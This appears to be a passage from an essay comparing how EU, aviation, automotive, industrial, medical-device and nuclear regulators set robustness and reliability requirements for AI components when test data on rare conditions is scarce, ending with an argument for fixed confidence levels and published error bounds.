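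The EU AI Act does not require the makers of general-purpose models to make them robust, though it requires cybersecurity for the most capable ones. A company that builds a medical classifier on a general-purpose model must still show that the whole system is robust, including the pretrained model.

Nolte and colleagues propose that harmonised standards and Commission guidelines define what each vague term technically requires, the level of robustness and consistency that providers must reach, and how to evaluate a system and its components. They leave the metrics and thresholds to later work and warn that standards can lag behind the technology. Their diagnosis is convincing, but their proposal leaves the hardest question to standards committees, which have no more data on rare conditions than the developers do.

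### Aviation

The AI Act's requirements reach aircraft through EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference include the aerodrome rules among those to be amended, so the changes should eventually affect a runway-sign detector.

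EASA sorts systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists people, a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may act with little or no human intervention. The runway alert would be Level 1, and a version that brakes by itself would probably be Level 2. How strict the requirements are depends on the level and the harm a failure could cause. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

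In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the evidence it expects. Applicants must show that the system works safely within its declared operational domain, test its robustness, link the results to the safety assessment, and control how they collect, select and label data. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, because putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

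According to EASA statements quoted by Halldale, the proposal does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation, and EASA will at first restrict how critical a function AI may perform. Operators have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Developers have to keep training and test data independent and ensure that both represent the conditions of use. For a detector with no recorded runs in snow, the simplest way to comply is to exclude snow from the declared domain.

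The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision, and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It also warns that a system operating outside its domain may stop answering or invent an answer without alerting the crew. This risk is a strong reason to require a runtime monitor, which would help even if nobody fully understands the network.

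#### Special conditions and draft standards

Regulators can approve a project before general rules exist by attaching a special condition, a requirement written for a novel feature that existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aircraft, requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective in EASA's first guidance paper on machine learning. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has put the same special condition out to consultation.

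The special condition makes guidance binding for a particular project, although the guidance was not written as a rule. The second issue of the paper, from 2024, still described its content as neither definitive nor detailed, and EASA expected research and industry standards to supply the accepted ways to comply. EASA says the proposed third issue, from June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

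EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and the American organisation SAE are still writing the main industry standard for AI in aviation, under the two names ED-324 and ARP6983. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* listed it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

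The draft covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. Freezing suits low-data uses, but a strict reading of the labelled-data requirement may exclude the autoencoder monitors and large pretrained models that suit sparse data best, since both learn mostly from unlabelled images.

### Cars and industrial machinery

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) must review after three years. Developers who choose to follow it derive requirements for the AI part from those of the vehicle, analyse weaknesses in the data, build an assurance argument and plan how to monitor the system in the field.

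For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that cause harm even though nothing is broken, such as a working camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Developers following ISO 21448 reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. This process addresses the low-data problem directly, but developers set the acceptance criteria themselves.

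EU rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the bound for tests without a failure, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the suggested limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The limit can guide a design, but no manufacturer could confirm by testing before launch that a vehicle meets it.

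Factories and process plants follow IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a permitted range of failure probabilities. A protective function that acts only occasionally may fail up to once in 10 demands at the lowest level and up to once in 10,000 at the highest. The standard predates modern AI and recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

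ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes how AI could be used in safety functions. It sorts uses by whether the AI makes safety decisions, helps engineers during development, or has no influence on safety. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, and those standards plus extra methods can cover the second. No known set of methods is enough for the third.

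A large neural network that makes safety decisions may therefore have no accepted route to approval on its own. The report describes adding a conventional supervisor or backup, as in runtime assurance. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a system against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. The committee was still drafting it in 2025.

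### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews higher-risk medical devices before sale. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training set, report results with confidence intervals and for relevant patient subgroups, and describe how they will monitor performance in use. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the reviewers that its approach is adequate.

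The FDA sets no general accuracy threshold, but many makers of AI tools that flag urgent scans have tested against a goal of 80%, which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must exceed. A classifier that recognised a disease in all twelve of a hospital's scans would miss this goal, because the lower end of its interval would be about 74%. With no errors, it would need at least 17 scans to pass.

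The FDA lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a model without a new application if the agency has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and what risks the changes bring. The AI Act contains a similar provision for changes that the provider documents at the first assessment. Under both, the developer has to choose the test before seeing the new model's results, so it can't pick a test because the model did well on it. But if the test set contains only a few rare cases, repeated use will gradually tune the model to them.

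US medical device law explicitly allows for scarce data. Under the FDA's humanitarian device exemption, a maker need not prove that a device is effective if it is for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The maker must still show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk. For a diagnostic device, the limit applies to the number of people tested. A classifier that reads every chest X-ray therefore could not qualify, however rare the disease, but a test for a few hundred suspected cases might.

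Similarly, EU guidance from 2024 allows "orphan" devices, which are for conditions affecting up to 12,000 people a year, to be approved on limited clinical data if the maker gathers more afterwards. Both rules accept more uncertainty because patients with rare diseases would otherwise have no option. That reasoning is weaker for a classifier when a specialist can already do the reading.

### Nuclear power

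Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals instead of detailed rules. A plant's operator must show in a safety case that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and this applies to AI as it does to any other equipment. Britain limits reliability claims for software to no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so an operator that needs higher reliability has to add a second, different system.

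The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no binding rules specific to AI when it published its AI strategy in 2023. A review it commissioned in 2024 examined more than 500 of its guides and found possible gaps in 71, including guides on periodic testing and monitoring. If a shared software fault could disable a safety function, the Commission's rules on digital control systems normally require the applicant to show that the plant can cope by other means, and a copy of the same neural network would not count.

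The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. They advise applicants to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how much autonomy the AI has, and to design the surrounding plant so that it stays safe if the AI fails. This is the same approach as Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. Of all the regimes, it depends least on examples of rare conditions.

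### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status | Who checks | Monitoring and fallback | When data is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider or a notified body | Human oversight and post-market monitoring; backup optional | Provider identifies and addresses gaps |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Aviation authorities | Performance indicators, alerts and human override | Data must represent the declared domain |
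| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Aviation authorities, if they accept it | Covers frozen models only | Not settled |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024, voluntary | Carmaker or a hired assessor | Measures in the vehicle and field monitoring | Developer argues that remaining gaps are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, no requirements | Nobody | Describes conventional supervisors and backups | No rule |
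| FDA guidance | Draft on AI devices from 2025; change plans already in use | FDA, before sale | Monitoring plan and pre-authorised updates | Exemption for some rare conditions |
| UK and US nuclear rules | General rules in force | Nuclear regulators | Independent protection | UK guidance caps reliability claims |

The regimes generally require developers to state where a system is meant to work and to monitor it after deployment. The AI Act refers to an intended purpose, EASA to an operational domain and the FDA to an intended patient population. Few rules require the system to recognise when it has left its intended domain, which is the harder task for a storm model or a classifier facing an unknown disease.

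Monitoring a system after deployment mostly means reviewing its records. TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes how to do this continuously. The operator defines a measurement and a limit for each requirement, and software repeats the measurements on a schedule or after a change. Failed checks can go to an outside auditor, so that the certificate stays current after the assessment. This works for properties that software can measure, such as image quality or response time, but not for the miss rate unless someone supplies the correct answers.

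Developers usually choose the required number, the test and the confidence level, and each choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a detector's miss rate in fog must be at most 10%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 independent foggy approaches without a miss, while 80% confidence takes 16 and 50% takes seven. In all three cases, the developer could report that the detector "meets the 10% requirement in fog".

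### Whether regulators should fix the numbers

Fixed numbers would make such claims comparable, stop developers from adjusting the target to fit the data they have, and give small companies a definite target. Aviation already sets a maximum probability for each class of harm, and an annex to IEC 61508 lists how many demands existing software must have handled without failure to support each integrity level. At 95% confidence, the required number ranges from 30 to 30,000, following the 3/p rule.

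A single miss rate for all AI components would be arbitrary. The right rate for the runway detector depended on having twelve images per sign, an attentive pilot and only a minor effect if the alert failed. The same network would need a different rate if it were connected to automatic brakes, or used by an airline whose aircraft taxi faster. Article 15's vague wording is partly excusable because the article has to cover toys as well as medical devices.

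Strict numerical limits can also do harm where data is sparse. If a regulator required proof of a miss rate of at most 5% for every disease, no supplier could offer a classifier for a disease with twelve known scans, even if it would help patients whose doctors have never seen a case. Suppliers might also combine rare diseases into larger groups until each group met the limit, and the fog result in the CUBICS data shows how much a combined figure can hide.

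It is better for regulators to set the safety objective for the whole system, as aviation does, because that objective depends on the harm and not on the technology. Developers can then derive the component's numerical target from their own design. Regulators can also fix the confidence level at 95% and require developers to publish the number of independent cases and the resulting bound for each stated condition.

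The AI Act already requires accuracy figures in the instructions for use, so a harmonised standard could add these details without a change in the law. The supplier whose classifier got all twelve scans right could still sell it, but the instructions would have to state that it might miss as many as 22% of cases of that disease.
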